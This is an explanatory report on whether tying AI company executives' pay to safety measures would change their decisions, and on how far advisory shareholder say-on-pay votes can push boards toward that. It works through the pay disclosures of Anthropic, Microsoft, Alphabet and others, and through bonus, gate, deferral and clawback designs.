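# Tying AI executives' pay to safety, and what shareholder votes on pay achieve

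## How executive pay and advisory votes work

Safety-linked pay is pay that depends on a stated safety measure or a judgement of safety performance. Some people propose it for the leaders of AI companies, and want shareholders to press for it through votes that a board may lawfully ignore. Would those leaders act differently if their pay depended on safety, and can such votes lead companies to adopt safety-linked pay?

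### The parts of pay

Shareholders of a listed US company elect its directors, who set the pay of the chief executive and other senior officers. Most boards delegate this work to a compensation committee, a small group of directors who often hire an outside consultant. The pay package has a fixed salary and several parts whose value can change.

The annual bonus is usually cash and depends on one year's results. Most of the rest comes in shares, which at large companies tend to be worth far more than the salary and bonus together. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a share. It "vests", and the executive owns the share, once the executive has met stated conditions, usually some years of service. An option is a right to buy a share later at a fixed price, normally the market price on the day of the grant. A performance share is a promise of shares whose number depends on results, typically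 over three years, so an executive with a target of 1,000 shares might get none or 2,000. If the share price is $100 on the day of the grant, then drops to $90 and stays there, the option is worth nothing, but the restricted stock unit still delivers a share worth $90.

Investors disagree about how much of executives' share-based pay should depend on results. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), a proxy adviser (a firm that recommends to investors how to vote), has become more flexible about this. Its *Proxy Voting Guidelines Benchmark Policy Changes for 2026* (2025) allows analysts to look favourably on a package in which most or all of the shares depend on time alone, provided that the executive must wait long enough to receive them or hold them long enough afterwards. Shares that depend only on time have no performance measures, so they cannot be tied to safety.

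An executive's yearly pay figure also depends on when the shares are counted. Companies now report share awards at their estimated value on the day they grant them. In November 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, proposed new tables. One of them would treat stock as earned when it vests and options as earned when the executive exercises them, according to the National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive Compensation Disclosure Rules*. The two methods can give very different totals for the same person in the same year.

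### From a measure to a payment

A safety measure fits most easily into the annual bonus or the performance shares. Early in the year, the committee chooses its measures, weights each one, and decides what result will count as on target. The safety measure can be an outcome measure, which counts harm that occurred or was avoided (such as the number of serious incidents), or an activity measure, which counts steps taken (such as tests run before a release). Alternatively, the committee can judge at the end of the year how well the executive did on safety.

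Take an invented chief executive with a salary of $1 million and a target bonus of $1.5 million. The committee gives revenue a weight of 50%, operating profit 40% and safety 10%. It scores each from 0 to 200%, where 100% means that the company hit the target. Suppose revenue scores 120%, profit 110% and safety 100%. The bonus is then:

$1.5 million × (0.5 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 1.0) = $1.5 million × 1.14 = $1.71 million

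If the safety score is zero and nothing else changes, the multiplier falls to 1.04 and the bonus falls by $150,000 to $1.56 million. The bonus is still above target because revenue and profit were good. An extra 20 points on the revenue score would have made up the whole loss. If the executive also received $10 million in shares that year, the safety part of the bonus, at target, would be 1.2% of a $12.5 million package.

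A committee can choose how much weight to give safety and how to tie it to pay. It could make safety a condition of receiving any bonus, in which case the same failure would cost the executive the entire $1.71 million. It could also act after setting the amount, by deferring payment for years or by taking back pay already given (a clawback). Both leave time for harm to come to light.

### One vote through the year

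Say on pay is a recurring vote on executive pay that a company puts to its shareholders. To show when the vote takes place, this section follows 2026 pay at a company whose financial year is the calendar year.

In early 2026, the committee sets salaries, grants shares and fixes the bonus formula. In early 2027, it scores the 2026 results and pays the bonus. Shareholders receive the proxy statement only after that, usually in the spring. It describes executive pay and the matters they will vote on.

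The proxy statement covers the "named executive officers", who are the chief executive, the chief financial officer and at least three others chosen by how much they earn. According to the SEC's investor bulletin *Say-on-Pay and Golden Parachute Votes*, the statement must include a table of each officer's pay over three years and a narrative, the Compensation Discussion and Analysis, that explains every material element of that pay. An investor would look in the narrative to see whether a bonus formula includes a safety measure. The SEC's November proposal would cut the list of officers to two in most cases, but Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) advises companies to prepare their 2027 proxy statements under the existing rules.

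Two rival firms, ISS and Glass Lewis, dominate the proxy advice business, according to A&O Shearman's *Proxy Advisory Firms Under Siege* (2026). For most larger companies, ISS analysts first compare the chief executive's pay with that of a peer group, generally 14 to 24 companies. They compare the company's rank on pay with its rank on shareholder returns and on financial performance, in both cases over five years. They also compare the five-year trend in pay with the trend in returns. If pay and performance look badly out of line, they examine details such as how demanding the goals were and how clearly the company explained them. None of the initial tests measures safety, so a company with a poor safety record and excellent returns could pass them all.

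An adverse recommendation will probably lower support for the resolution but does not always defeat it, according to EIN Presswire's *2026 Annual Report and Proxy Season*. Shareholders then vote for or against the resolution, or abstain, at the annual meeting, which is often in May. Brokers cannot vote on it for clients who have not given them instructions. The company must publish preliminary results within four business days.

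By the time shareholders vote in May 2027, the company has paid out most of the money for 2026. In *How Much Impact Does Say-on-Pay Have on Executive Compensation?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, John Barry of Rice University stresses that the vote comes after the board has set pay and the company has delivered its results, so it can influence that year's pay only if directors anticipate it. The committee will normally have set the 2027 bonus formula by then too. The vote can therefore prompt a change in the formula for 2028 at the earliest, unless the committee reopens one it has already set.

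The board largely decides for itself how to respond to the vote. The company must state in its next Compensation Discussion and Analysis whether it took the result into account and, if so, how. A company that changed nothing can meet this requirement by saying so.

No law sets a pass mark for say-on-pay votes, and boards watch thresholds set by proxy advisers. When support falls below 70% of votes cast, ISS reviews the board's response and decides case by case whether to recommend votes against members of the compensation committee, the next say-on-pay resolution, or both. It checks whether the company met with its large investors, reported what the dissenters objected to, and made specific changes in response. ISS expects the strongest response from companies whose support falls below 50%. Glass Lewis uses an 80% threshold for similar purposes, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn.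 It will keep its current benchmark policy for the 2027 season and, according to Mondaq's *Glass Lewis Shifts To Multi-Perspective Research Model* (2026), will let clients choose among four research perspectives from September 2027.

A "low vote" here means support below 70%. Resolutions are rarely defeated outright, but even when one passes comfortably with 65% support, the directors on the committee may still face opposition the following year.

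### The legal basis

Some companies held say-on-pay votes voluntarily before Congress required them. Section 951 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of July 2010, created the requirement by adding section 14A to the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Companies subject to the federal proxy rules must hold the vote at least once every three years. At least once every six years, they must also ask shareholders whether to hold it every one, two or three years, and that vote is also advisory. A separate advisory vote covers "golden parachutes", payments to executives that depend on a merger or sale of the company.

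Emerging growth companies, which are recently listed and have revenue below a set limit, are exempt from holding advisory votes on pay. A company that loses this status generally has one year to hold its first vote. If it had the status for less than two years, it has until three years after its first public sale of shares.

The SEC's *Shareholder Approval of Executive Compensation and Golden Parachute Compensation* (2011) put the act into effect, chiefly through Rule 14a-21. The rule, available in LegalFix's *Shareholder approval of executive compensation*, includes a one-sentence model resolution in which shareholders approve the named executive officers' pay as disclosed in the proxy statement. Companies may word the resolution differently, but it must cover those officers' pay and no one else's. Shareholders do not vote on pay practices for staff in general, even if the company describes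 how those practices affect risk-taking. They consider risk in the vote only where it is a material part of how the company pays the named officers. At an AI company, the resolution would ordinarily not cover the bonuses of the researchers and engineers who build and test the systems.

Congress specified that the non-binding vote does not overrule any decision of the company or its board, and does not change or add to directors' fiduciary duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders. A director therefore does not breach any duty merely by leaving pay unchanged after shareholders vote heavily against it. In one case, shareholders voted 59% of their shares against a set of pay increases. InsightZS's *Shareholders Can Have Their Say on Executive Pay, But Not Much Else* reports that a federal judge in Delaware still presumed the board's decision valid and held that Dodd-Frank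 had not made executive pay any easier to challenge in court.

### Four kinds of vote

Shareholders can express a view on pay through four ballot items, and it is easy to confuse what each one can do.

| Vote | Who puts it forward | What shareholders decide | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say on pay | The company, at least every three years | Yes or no to the named officers' pay as a whole | Advisory |
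| Shareholder proposal | A shareholder | Whether to ask the board for a specific change | Usually advisory |
| Director election | Normally the company | Who sits on the board | Binding, under the company's own voting rules |
| Share plan approval | The company, when it wants a new plan or more shares | Whether the company may grant shares under the plan | Binding |

A shareholder proposal can name a safety measure, but getting it onto the ballot is difficult. SEC Rule 14a-8 determines when a company must include a proposal in its proxy materials, although the SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) would abolish the rule and leave the matter to state law and company documents. The rule lets companies omit proposals about their ordinary business, and SEC staff have considered both a proposal's subject and how far it "micromanages" the company. Between mid-February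 and mid-May 2025, the staff dealt with more than 110 requests on this ground and sided with the company in more than 60% of them, EIN Presswire reports. A proposal that dictated an exact bonus formula would presumably be more exposed to the micromanagement objection than one that asked the committee to report on whether safety should count.

Shareholders can object to executive pay by voting against the directors who set it. Before Dodd-Frank, investors who disliked a pay package often voted against members of the compensation committee, according to EIN Presswire's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Changes*. ISS still directs its pay concerns at the full committee when there is no say-on-pay vote on the ballot, according to EIN Presswire's *ISS Annual Policy Survey Signals 2027 Changes* (2026). The effect of a majority vote against a director depends on the company's voting rules. Under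 plurality voting, an unopposed candidate can win with a single vote in favour, but many large companies instead require a director who fails to win a majority to offer to resign.

The vote on a share plan is binding because New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq listing rules require shareholder approval for most such plans. ISS scores a plan on its cost, its terms and the company's record of past grants, and gives credit for a sufficient clawback policy and for performance conditions on the chief executive's awards. But a plan often supplies shares to much of the workforce, so shareholders who reject one to correct a single executive's incentives may also deprive many employees of their awards.

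A say-on-pay vote is a single yes-or-no vote on the whole pay package, so shareholders cannot use it by itself to ask for a safety measure. A shareholder who votes no because the bonus ignores safety casts the same vote as one who thinks the chief executive earns too much or one who dislikes a special grant of shares. Directors see only the total, so they rely on shareholders to explain their votes in meetings, letters or public statements. This has become harder since February 2025, when the SEC's staff revised its guidance on when an investor's contacts with a company could make the investor ineligible to use a short ownership filing meant for passive holders. Many asset managers became more careful about what they say to companies as a result. Partly for this reason, ISS changed its 2026 policy, under which a company that tried but failed to learn why its shareholders objected may now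 explain its changes without citing their views.

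## What the leaders of AI companies are paid for now

The pay of AI companies' leaders depends mainly on the value of their companies' shares. Microsoft comes closest to tying pay to safety. In the financial year ending in June 2025, a tenth of its chief executive's cash bonus depended on cybersecurity, and that part came to about 1% of his total pay.

### Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed the prospectus for its stock market listing on October 26, 2026. According to Financial Express, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, received $17.96 million for 2025, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, received $16.41 million. Dario Amodei's pay included $654,167 in salary, $9.26 million in restricted stock units, $4.03 million in options and $4.01 million in other items, mostly personal security and money from a share buyback. These items add up to his total pay, so he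 received no annual bonus for 2025 that a safety score could have changed.

The restricted stock units carry two conditions. The first is continued service, with one-twelfth of the units granted in June 2025 due to vest in February 2026 and the rest quarterly after that. The second is that the registration statement for the listing must take effect. Anthropic treats this as a performance condition, according to NDTV Profit, though it requires only that the company go public. The options granted in June 2025 vested monthly through that year. Press accounts of the prospectus mention no safety condition on any of these awards, but the detailed terms could include one.

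Anthropic says the awards are meant to retain its leaders and align their incentives with long-term shareholder value. In June 2025, each of the Amodeis received 1,717,000 units, which the company counted as $9.26 million of pay. By the end of the year, the same units were worth about $30.3 million, at $17.66 a share, solely because the company's value had risen.

The board raised their pay again in 2026. Each sibling's salary rose from $700,000 to $915,000 in January and to $1.38 million in July. In February each received 1,431,490 options and 2,374,010 restricted stock units, and in July another 537,430 units. At $17.66 a share, the February units alone were worth about $42 million, more than four times the value Anthropic had put on the previous year's units. These awards again depend on service and the listing.

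Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, received only $720,250 in 2025, but he had been given 14 million options when he joined in 2024. They vest over four years of service, and he profits from them only if the share price is above $1.30.

Anthropic's clawback policy covers financial restatements, which are corrections to published accounts. As Financial Express describes the policy, an unsafe model release would not trigger it unless the accounts also turned out to be wrong. If the company dismisses either of the Amodeis without cause, severance agreements signed in October 2026 provide 24 months of salary and an extra 12 months of vesting on time-based awards.

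Unusually, Anthropic's founders have pledged to give 80% of their shares in the company to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei made US$18 million in 2025*. If they do, they will keep only a fifth of any gain in the value of those shares. The pledge may reduce the share price's influence on their decisions, but it does not make their pay depend on safety.

After Anthropic's listing, a compensation committee will oversee executive pay and could add a safety measure to later awards. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, chairs the committee, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (Wang, Kerber and Dastin, 2026) reports that the company's seven co-founders together direct 50.1% of the votes on key matters. Neil Shah, who chairs the Long-Term Benefit Trust that helps protect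 Anthropic's mission, receives a fixed annual fee that does not vary with the share price or the company's safety record.

### SpaceX, Alphabet, Amazon and OpenAI

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, paid its chief executive, Elon Musk, $54,080 in 2025, before it went public. It has also promised him a large award of restricted shares with extra voting power. The Straits Times reports that he will receive them if the company's market value reaches $7.5 trillion and it puts 1 million people on Mars. Neither condition refers to the safety of xAI's models. A serious failure at xAI would reduce his chance of earning the award if it lowered SpaceX's market value or delayed the Mars programme. But an AI product that investors liked would bring him closer to the market-value target whether or not it was safe.

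Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's owner, Alphabet, had reported pay of $10.9 million for 2025, including $8.8 million for personal security. Companies must also report "compensation actually paid", which includes changes in the value of shares that an executive has not yet received. By that measure, Pichai's pay was $213.9 million. Andrew Jassy of Amazon had reported pay of $2.1 million, mainly for travel and security, but $13.2 million by the second measure.

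These gaps affect how much a safety bonus could do. If Alphabet had tied the whole $2.1 million to safety, that would have been about 1% of what Pichai earned by the second method. A measure that applied to his shares could have a much larger effect. Courtney Yu of Equilar, which collects data on executive pay, told Reuters that chief executives who founded their companies can often live off the shares they already own and tend to take little annual pay.

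OpenAI is still a private company and does not have to publish a proxy statement, so outsiders have no equivalent document showing what its leaders must achieve to earn their pay.

### Microsoft's security bonus

Microsoft introduced its security measure after intruders broke into its Exchange Online email service in the summer of 2023. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board reported on April 2, 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft had given too little priority to investing in security, according to VietnamPlus' *Dấu ấn điều hành của CEO Satya Nadella tại Microsoft*.

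Later that year Microsoft tied part of its senior leaders' bonuses to security, starting with the financial year from July 2024 to June 2025. According to Microsoft's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025), the company added security as a category in the "operational" part of the bonus, which directors judge at the end of the year. To make room, it merged two existing categories, one for products and strategy and one for customers and other stakeholders.

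Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had also asked for a smaller cash bonus for the year to June 2024 because of the company's security problems. He received $5.2 million, which was $2.3 million below his target. This was a one-off decision, made before the new bonus formula applied. Under that formula, the worst possible security score would take $750,000 off his target bonus.

The target bonus for the year to June 2025 was again $7.5 million, or three times his salary of $2.5 million. Each category could score from 0 to 200%. The proxy statement gives the weights and scores, from which the payment for each part follows:

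| Part of Nadella's bonus | Weight | Score | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue and operating profit | 70% | 117% | $6,142,500 |
| Security | 10% | 140% | $1,050,000 |
| Products, customers and stakeholders | 10% | 160% | $1,200,000 |
| Culture | 10% | 155% | $1,162,500 |
| Total | 100% | 127.4% | $9,555,000 |

Nadella's bonus would still have been $8.5 million, 13% more than his target, if the directors had scored security at zero, and $10 million if they had given it the maximum score. That $1.5 million range was about 1.6% of his total reported pay that year, which was $96.5 million according to Windows Central. The amount he actually earned for security was about 1.1% of the total.

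That total includes stock at an accounting value well above its target. An on-target security score was worth 1.25% of his $60 million target package (salary, target bonus and $50 million of stock).

Most of the money is in the stock, and the formula for it doesn't include security. Nadella's stock awards are all performance shares, for which the company measured four kinds of revenue growth that year: Azure and other cloud services (weighted 35%), the rest of Microsoft's cloud business (35%), consumer services (15%), and Xbox content and services (15%). Each year's results count towards a third of each of three overlapping awards with targets of $50 million apiece, so a single year determines $50 million of stock at target. Xbox accounted for $7.5 million of that, ten times the $750,000 that depended on security.

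Microsoft then cuts the number of shares by up to 25% or raises it by up to 50%, depending on how its three-year shareholder return ranks against the other companies in the S&P 500. The award that finished in June 2025 earned the full increase, which took the payout from about 108% of target to about 162%. On a $50 million target, that added shares worth about $27 million at the price used for the grant. A major security failure could reduce this stock only if it drove away customers or depressed the share price.

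The directors justified the 140% score largely by listing Microsoft's activities. They credited Nadella with leading the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide programme to which Microsoft dedicated the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers. They also cited progress in protecting the company's systems, a new programme with European governments, and help for more than 700 rural hospitals. Microsoft listed "cybersecurity risk identification, mitigation, and reduction" among the possible indicators, but its published explanation of the score doesn't include the number of breaches or of customers harmed. Readers therefore have little basis for judging whether a score of 140% was more justified than 100% or 80%.

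Cybersecurity is also narrower than AI safety. The measure covers the protection of Microsoft and its customers from attackers, so a company could do well on it while selling an AI model that gave dangerous advice. Nadella's work on AI counted toward other parts of his bonus. Under products, the directors credited him with more than 100 million monthly users of Microsoft's Copilot apps and more than two gigawatts of new computing capacity. Under culture, they cited his leadership on AI policy, including the promotion of "responsible AI innovation and diffusion", alongside sustainability and compliance. Responsible AI therefore had some influence on his pay but was not weighted separately.

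For the other four named officers, the operational part makes up half of the bonus, compared with 30% for Nadella. Half of their stock vests over four years of service, and the other half depends on the same revenue and shareholder-return measures as Nadella's.

Microsoft's clawback is broader than the one reported at Anthropic. Besides restatements, it covers significant legal or compliance violations that an executive committed, knew of or was wilfully blind to. The committee may then seek to recover both cash and stock from that period, including stock that vested only with time. This puts far more of an executive's pay at risk than the security score does. But the committee has to find a violation, so a careless release that broke no rule might not trigger the clawback.

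According to Rediff's *How Much Is Satya Nadella Paid?*, Nadella's reported pay fell to $90.6 million in the year to June 2026, including $77.5 million in stock and a $10.3 million cash bonus. If the directors kept the previous year's weights and target, the security score could have changed that total by at most 1.7%.

Weaker Xbox revenue probably does not explain the fall in Satya Nadella's reported total pay, though *Microsoft says Stripe's Collison brings 'deep expertise in technology'* (Constantin, 2026) links the two. *Il calo di Xbox frena il compenso di Satya Nadella* (Multiplayer.it) adds that every other unit met or beat its goals. Nadella's cash bonus rose, and the whole fall came from the stock figure. Under the method in the 2025 proxy statement, Microsoft estimates that figure when it sets the year's goals, before it knows the results. Weak Xbox sales would instead reduce the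 number of shares he eventually receives. Shareholders will vote on the package at the meeting on December 8, 2026 (Microsoft, *Annual Meeting*).

### AI measures in other companies' bonus plans

A small number of companies other than the AI developers have begun to include AI in their executives' incentive plans, mostly to speed up its use. Haggerty reports in *AI in Incentive Plans* that the pay consultancy Pearl Meyer reviewed about 2,500 proxy statements filed in 2026 and found 58 companies, or 2%, that took AI into account in executives' incentives. Only 12% of those, about seven companies, had an explicit AI measure. Another 60% included AI in broader goals for technology or reorganisation, and 28% considered it when judging an executive's individual performance.

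Most of the 58 reward adopting AI, building skills or reorganising work around it. Haggerty gives no exact count for adoption and none at all for safety. A few of the examples touch on risk. One company's individual goals for an executive include setting guidelines for the use of AI and managing the risks. A financial services company rewards milestones in AI governance, but it also rewards adoption and deployment in the same set of goals, so an executive might make up for weak governance with a fast rollout.

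Some companies give AI goals more weight in executive pay than Microsoft gives security. *AI as a Performance Metric*, by Batish and Gordon, collects examples from proxy statements filed in 2025. The chipmaker Qorvo based 20% of a long-term award on exploring and deploying AI tools that would raise productivity. Recursion Pharmaceuticals based about 16.7% of its annual bonus on leading "the data and AI revolution" in drug research. Juniper Networks, which makes networking equipment, gave a 10% weight to winning "the AI opportunity" and linked that goal to revenue growth. None of the article's examples rewards an executive for making AI safer.

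Ralph Lauren planned to replace its citizenship and sustainability measures with a scorecard on executives' knowledge and use of AI. An industrial company in Haggerty's review replaced an environmental, social and governance measure with one for AI adoption, weighted at about 5%. Room in a bonus formula is limited, so a safety measure would have to compete for it.

Most of these companies use AI or sell equipment for it, so their plans are weak evidence of what a developer of advanced models would choose. The plans do show some of the practical problems. Haggerty points out that a deployment target can reward an executive for rolling out tools that hardly anyone uses. According to an article on Pearl Meyer's website, badly designed measures could also create risk by leading executives to rush the adoption of AI.

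## The case for tying pay to safety

Supporters of safety-linked pay argue that paying AI executives mainly in shares encourages them to take risks that the rest of society would refuse, because shareholders can lose only the value of their shares, while an AI system could also harm people who own none. They add that tying pay to a safety measure would direct executives' attention to safety and give outsiders a published target to hold the company to.

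### A gamble that suits shareholders

Suppose an AI company worth $100 billion is deciding whether to release a new model. There is a 90% chance that the release goes well and adds $20 billion to the company's value. There is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that destroys the company and does $500 billion of harm in all, including the $100 billion that its shareholders lose. The expected results are:

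Shareholders: 0.9 × $20 billion − 0.1 × $100 billion = a gain of $8 billion

Society: 0.9 × $20 billion − 0.1 × $500 billion = a loss of $32 billion

The two results differ because shareholders bear none of the other $400 billion of harm. A leader who owns 1% of the shares gains $200 million if the release goes well and loses $1 billion if it ends in catastrophe. With a 10% chance of catastrophe, the leader's expected gain is $80 million. To deter the leader, the company would have to make them forfeit more than $800 million after a catastrophe, on top of the loss on their shares. The forfeiture would have to be $4 billion for the leader to bear 1% of the harm to others as well as 1% of the shareholders' gains and losses.

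This arithmetic assumes the leader cares only about expected money. A leader who dreaded losing a fortune or causing a catastrophe would need a smaller penalty, or none.

The argument comes from banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, many critics blamed bonuses that rewarded short-term results. *Regulating Bankers' Pay* (Bebchuk and Spamann, 2010) identified a separate problem: share-based pay gave bank executives "a highly levered bet on the value of banks' assets". If a bank has $100 of assets and owes $95 to depositors and bondholders, its shareholders keep all of a $10 gain but lose only their $5 if the assets fall by $10. The depositors, the bondholders or the government must absorb the rest. If the two results are equally likely, the expected gain is zero for the assets as a whole but $2.50 for the shareholders. The problem is worse at banks with less capital of their own (Taipei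 Times, 2010).

Bebchuk (2009) stresses that this would be true even if executives' pay perfectly matched long-term shareholders' interests. The same applies to the AI company in the example, whose shareholders expect to gain $8 billion however long they hold their shares. An AI company may have far less debt than a bank, but the people it could harm are in a similar position to the bank's creditors, although they never chose to lend it money.

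Courts can narrow the gap by making a company pay for the harm it causes, up to the value of its assets. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, concludes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly pay a claim of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. Smaller developers are more likely to run out of money. The limited-loss argument is therefore strongest for disasters that cost more than the company is worth. It also applies to smaller harms that victims cannot trace to a particular developer, a problem Trout thinks is likely when many AI agents interact.

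Trout thinks limited assets matter less than some other problems, including the race for market share and founders' overconfidence. An article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma in which each company has reason to cut corners because it cannot trust its rivals to hold back, even if all would prefer to slow down.

Both problems make the leader in the example harder to deter. If holding back would cost the company $10 billion because a rival would release first, the leader's expected gain from releasing would rise to $180 million, and the forfeiture would have to exceed $1.8 billion to deter them. If there were no rival but the leader wrongly believed that the chance of catastrophe was 1%, they would expect to gain $188 million, and the forfeiture would have to exceed $18.8 billion.

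### Attention and accountability

The other arguments for safety-linked pay do not require such large sums. A chief executive has many goals, and the bonus formula shows which ones the board will check at the end of the year. Staff can read the formula too. Boards already use pay this way to speed up the adoption of AI. But according to Haggerty, many companies that invest heavily in AI have left AI out of their incentive plans, so pay is not the only way for a board to show what it wants.

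*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, a commentary for Fortune (Sharma, 2026), describes a launch that the safety team wants to delay for more testing. The sales team wants to go ahead, and the chief financial officer can see that a delay would cause a revenue shortfall that quarter. Unless the board is willing to accept the shortfall, he writes, the safety team is left arguing with "people whose targets depend on the launch". If some of those people's targets also depended on safety, the safety team might have more allies.

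Some evidence from British finance suggests that personal consequences can change how senior people behave. Wearden's *Corporate Governance for Frontier AI Labs* cites a report on Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which makes named managers answerable for particular parts of a financial firm. The report found that senior leaders meaningfully changed their practices once they became individually liable for harm. This supports safety-linked pay only indirectly, because legal liability threatens a manager with more than a smaller bonus.

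Investors argued for both attention and accountability at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and develops AI models. In May 2026, Meta's shareholders were due to vote on a proposal asking the board to assess whether it could tie senior executives' pay to improvements in child safety. Proxy Impact, a firm that advises investors on voting, filed the proposal for the investor Lisette Cooper. Thirteen other investors, who together held $800 million of Meta's shares, co-filed it.

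According to the firm's press release (PR Newswire, 2026), Meta had recently disclosed a bonus plan that could pay each executive hundreds of millions of dollars, with the full amount due only if the company's market value reached $9 trillion by 2031. Cooper argued that rewarding such rapid growth would also rapidly increase harm to children. Michael Passoff, Proxy Impact's chief executive, described "making child safety financially significant to leadership" as a way to protect the company's long-term value. In March, a New Mexico court had imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta in a child safety case.

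Passoff argues partly from shareholders' own interests. If lawsuits and fines will eventually reduce Meta's profits, a safety measure could help shareholders by making executives act before that happens. This argument does not depend on shareholders' interests differing from society's, so it could persuade investors who care only about returns. It is less useful in the $100 billion example, where shareholders expect to profit from the dangerous release even after counting the loss of their company.

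The proposal's supporters also argue that such measures make a company's practice match its commitments. A general promise to take safety seriously is difficult to check. If a company publishes a target, a weight and a result, investors and journalists can ask why executives received a bonus in a year when it missed the target. Passoff suggests that Meta could use data it already has, such as reports of harassment and the number of underage accounts it removes. These numbers would need careful interpretation. For example, removals might rise because Meta enforced its rules better or because more children signed up.

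Publication helps only if the company reveals enough for readers to judge the score, which Microsoft has not done for its security measure.

### How each design would change the decision

A board could penalise a leader for a catastrophe or for the decision that risked one. In the $100 billion example, a penalty that follows only a catastrophe has a 10% chance of applying, so it must exceed $800 million. A penalty for releasing a model that has not passed its safety tests is certain to apply, so it needs to exceed only $80 million. Supporters therefore have a strong reason to favour activity measures over outcome measures, provided that the tests can identify the dangerous release.

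Suppose the leader also has a target bonus of $10 million and is due to receive $100 million in new shares that year. The table shows what the leader would lose under five designs. The first four penalise the release itself, and the fifth, a clawback, applies only after a catastrophe.

| Design | Terms | Leader's loss | Loss needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted measure | Safety counts for 10% of the bonus and scores zero | $1 million | More than $80 million |
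| Multiplier | A poor safety score halves the whole bonus | $5 million | More than $80 million |
| Gate on the bonus | A failure on safety cancels the bonus | $10 million | More than $80 million |
| Gate on new shares | A failure on safety cancels the year's shares | $100 million | More than $80 million |
| Clawback | The company recovers $500 million of past pay | $500 million | More than $800 million |

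**Weighted measures, multipliers and gates.** Under a weighted measure, such as Microsoft's, good revenue can offset poor safety. A multiplier makes this harder because the safety score scales the whole bonus up or down, including the part earned through revenue. A gate goes further by paying no bonus at all unless the safety result is acceptable. California's law on electric utilities raises the possibility of such a gate, under which a company would deny executives all incentive pay after a catastrophic wildfire that killed someone.

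None of these designs would deter the leader in the example if it applied only to the bonus. They would also do little if they counted only past harm, because a company destroyed by a catastrophe won't pay a bonus anyway. Outcome measures are more useful for accidents the company survives, which may be warnings of something worse.

**Deferral.** Suppose the release in the example looks successful at first, the shares rise, and any catastrophe comes three years later. A leader who could sell immediately would make $200 million and avoid the later loss. If the leader had to keep the shares for five years, the expected gain would fall back to $80 million.

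Bebchuk (2012) described the same problem in testimony to the US Senate, saying that executives had been able to cash out large amounts based on short-term results, even when this created an excessive risk of a later collapse. One proposal for banks would stop executives from selling their shares until two to four years after they leave. This would make them think like long-term shareholders, but long-term shareholders in the example still favour the release.

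A clawback of past pay could take more from a leader than their remaining shares are worth, but only if the leader has received enough pay and the company, or whoever takes over its claims after a collapse, can recover it.

US stock exchanges require listed companies to have a clawback policy, but the required policy covers only accounting restatements. A company that corrects its accounts must recover any incentive pay executives received above what they would have received under the correct figures. A dangerous release doesn't make previous years' revenue or profit figures wrong, so there is no excess pay to recover. The rule also excludes shares that depend only on years of service. A company that wants to recover pay after a safety failure therefore needs its own broader policy, with rules for what counts as a failure, who decides and how far back the company can go.

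Executives can also receive debt-like pay, which behaves more like a bond than a share. A bond pays a fixed amount if the company survives, however well it does, and loses value if the company fails. In *Reducing Incentives for Risk-Taking*, Bebchuk and Spamann propose tying bank executives' pay to a percentage of the combined value of the bank's common shares, preferred shares and bonds.

Suppose the AI company in the example had also issued $50 billion of bonds, which would become worthless in a catastrophe but gain nothing from a successful release. A leader with 1% of both the shares and the bonds would still gain $200 million if the release went well, but would lose $1.5 billion if it went badly. The expected gain would fall from $80 million to $30 million. The leader would expect to lose from the release only if the company had issued more than $80 billion of bonds.

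The economists Alex Edmans and Qi Liu made a related case in 2011 for paying managers partly in "inside debt", such as company pensions and deferred pay that the manager could lose in a bankruptcy. They compared it with a bonus paid only if the company stays solvent, which disappears in any bankruptcy, however much creditors recover. The value of inside debt in a bankruptcy depends on how much the company has left, so the manager still has a reason to limit the damage once the company is in trouble.

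Debt-like pay suits a bank better than an AI company. Many of the people who lose money when a bank fails hold its bonds or deposits, so a broad basket of the bank's securities captures much of the harm. People harmed by an AI system usually hold no claim on the company, so a basket of its securities would miss their losses. Debt-like pay would make leaders more afraid of destroying the company, but it would not make them consider harm that the company could survive.

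**Cash pay for risk assessors.** Many AI companies pay their staff, including those who assess whether a model is safe to release, largely in shares. Some people concerned about AI risk propose paying these assessors in cash instead. An assessor with $5 million of shares in the example's company would expect to gain $400,000 if the release went ahead, while one with $5 million in cash would gain nothing by approving it. This costs much less than changing how the company pays everyone, because few of its staff assess risk.

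A reasonable objection to paying assessors in cash is that an assessor who owns shares and still recommends a delay is risking their own money, which may make the warning more convincing to colleagues. Colleagues may also feel more loyalty to someone with the same stake in the company. But a sound process would act on the quality of the assessment, regardless of how much money the assessor stood to lose. Cash pay for assessors also leaves the chief executive's incentives unchanged, so it helps only if the company listens to them.

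### Proposals for AI companies

Few published proposals for governing AI companies ask them to tie their leaders' pay to safety. The Meta proposal comes close, but it concerns children's safety on social media and asks only for a study. Sharma asks boards, before they approve a launch, to find out how a 90-day delay would affect cash, financial forecasts and pay. He also wants clear consequences for managers who override a safeguard without permission. Those consequences could include a loss of pay, which has the advantage that a company could penalize the decision without waiting for a disaster.

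Other writers focus more on who makes decisions. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, propose changing state corporate law to require AI startups to have a board committee on AI safety. Its three members would be independent directors with expertise in the subject, and they would oversee safety audits and a compliance framework. The proposal does not include safety-linked pay. Wearden's research agenda lists about 60 open questions, including how companies should design pay to make committees more independent, but not whether executives should earn less when a model proves unsafe.

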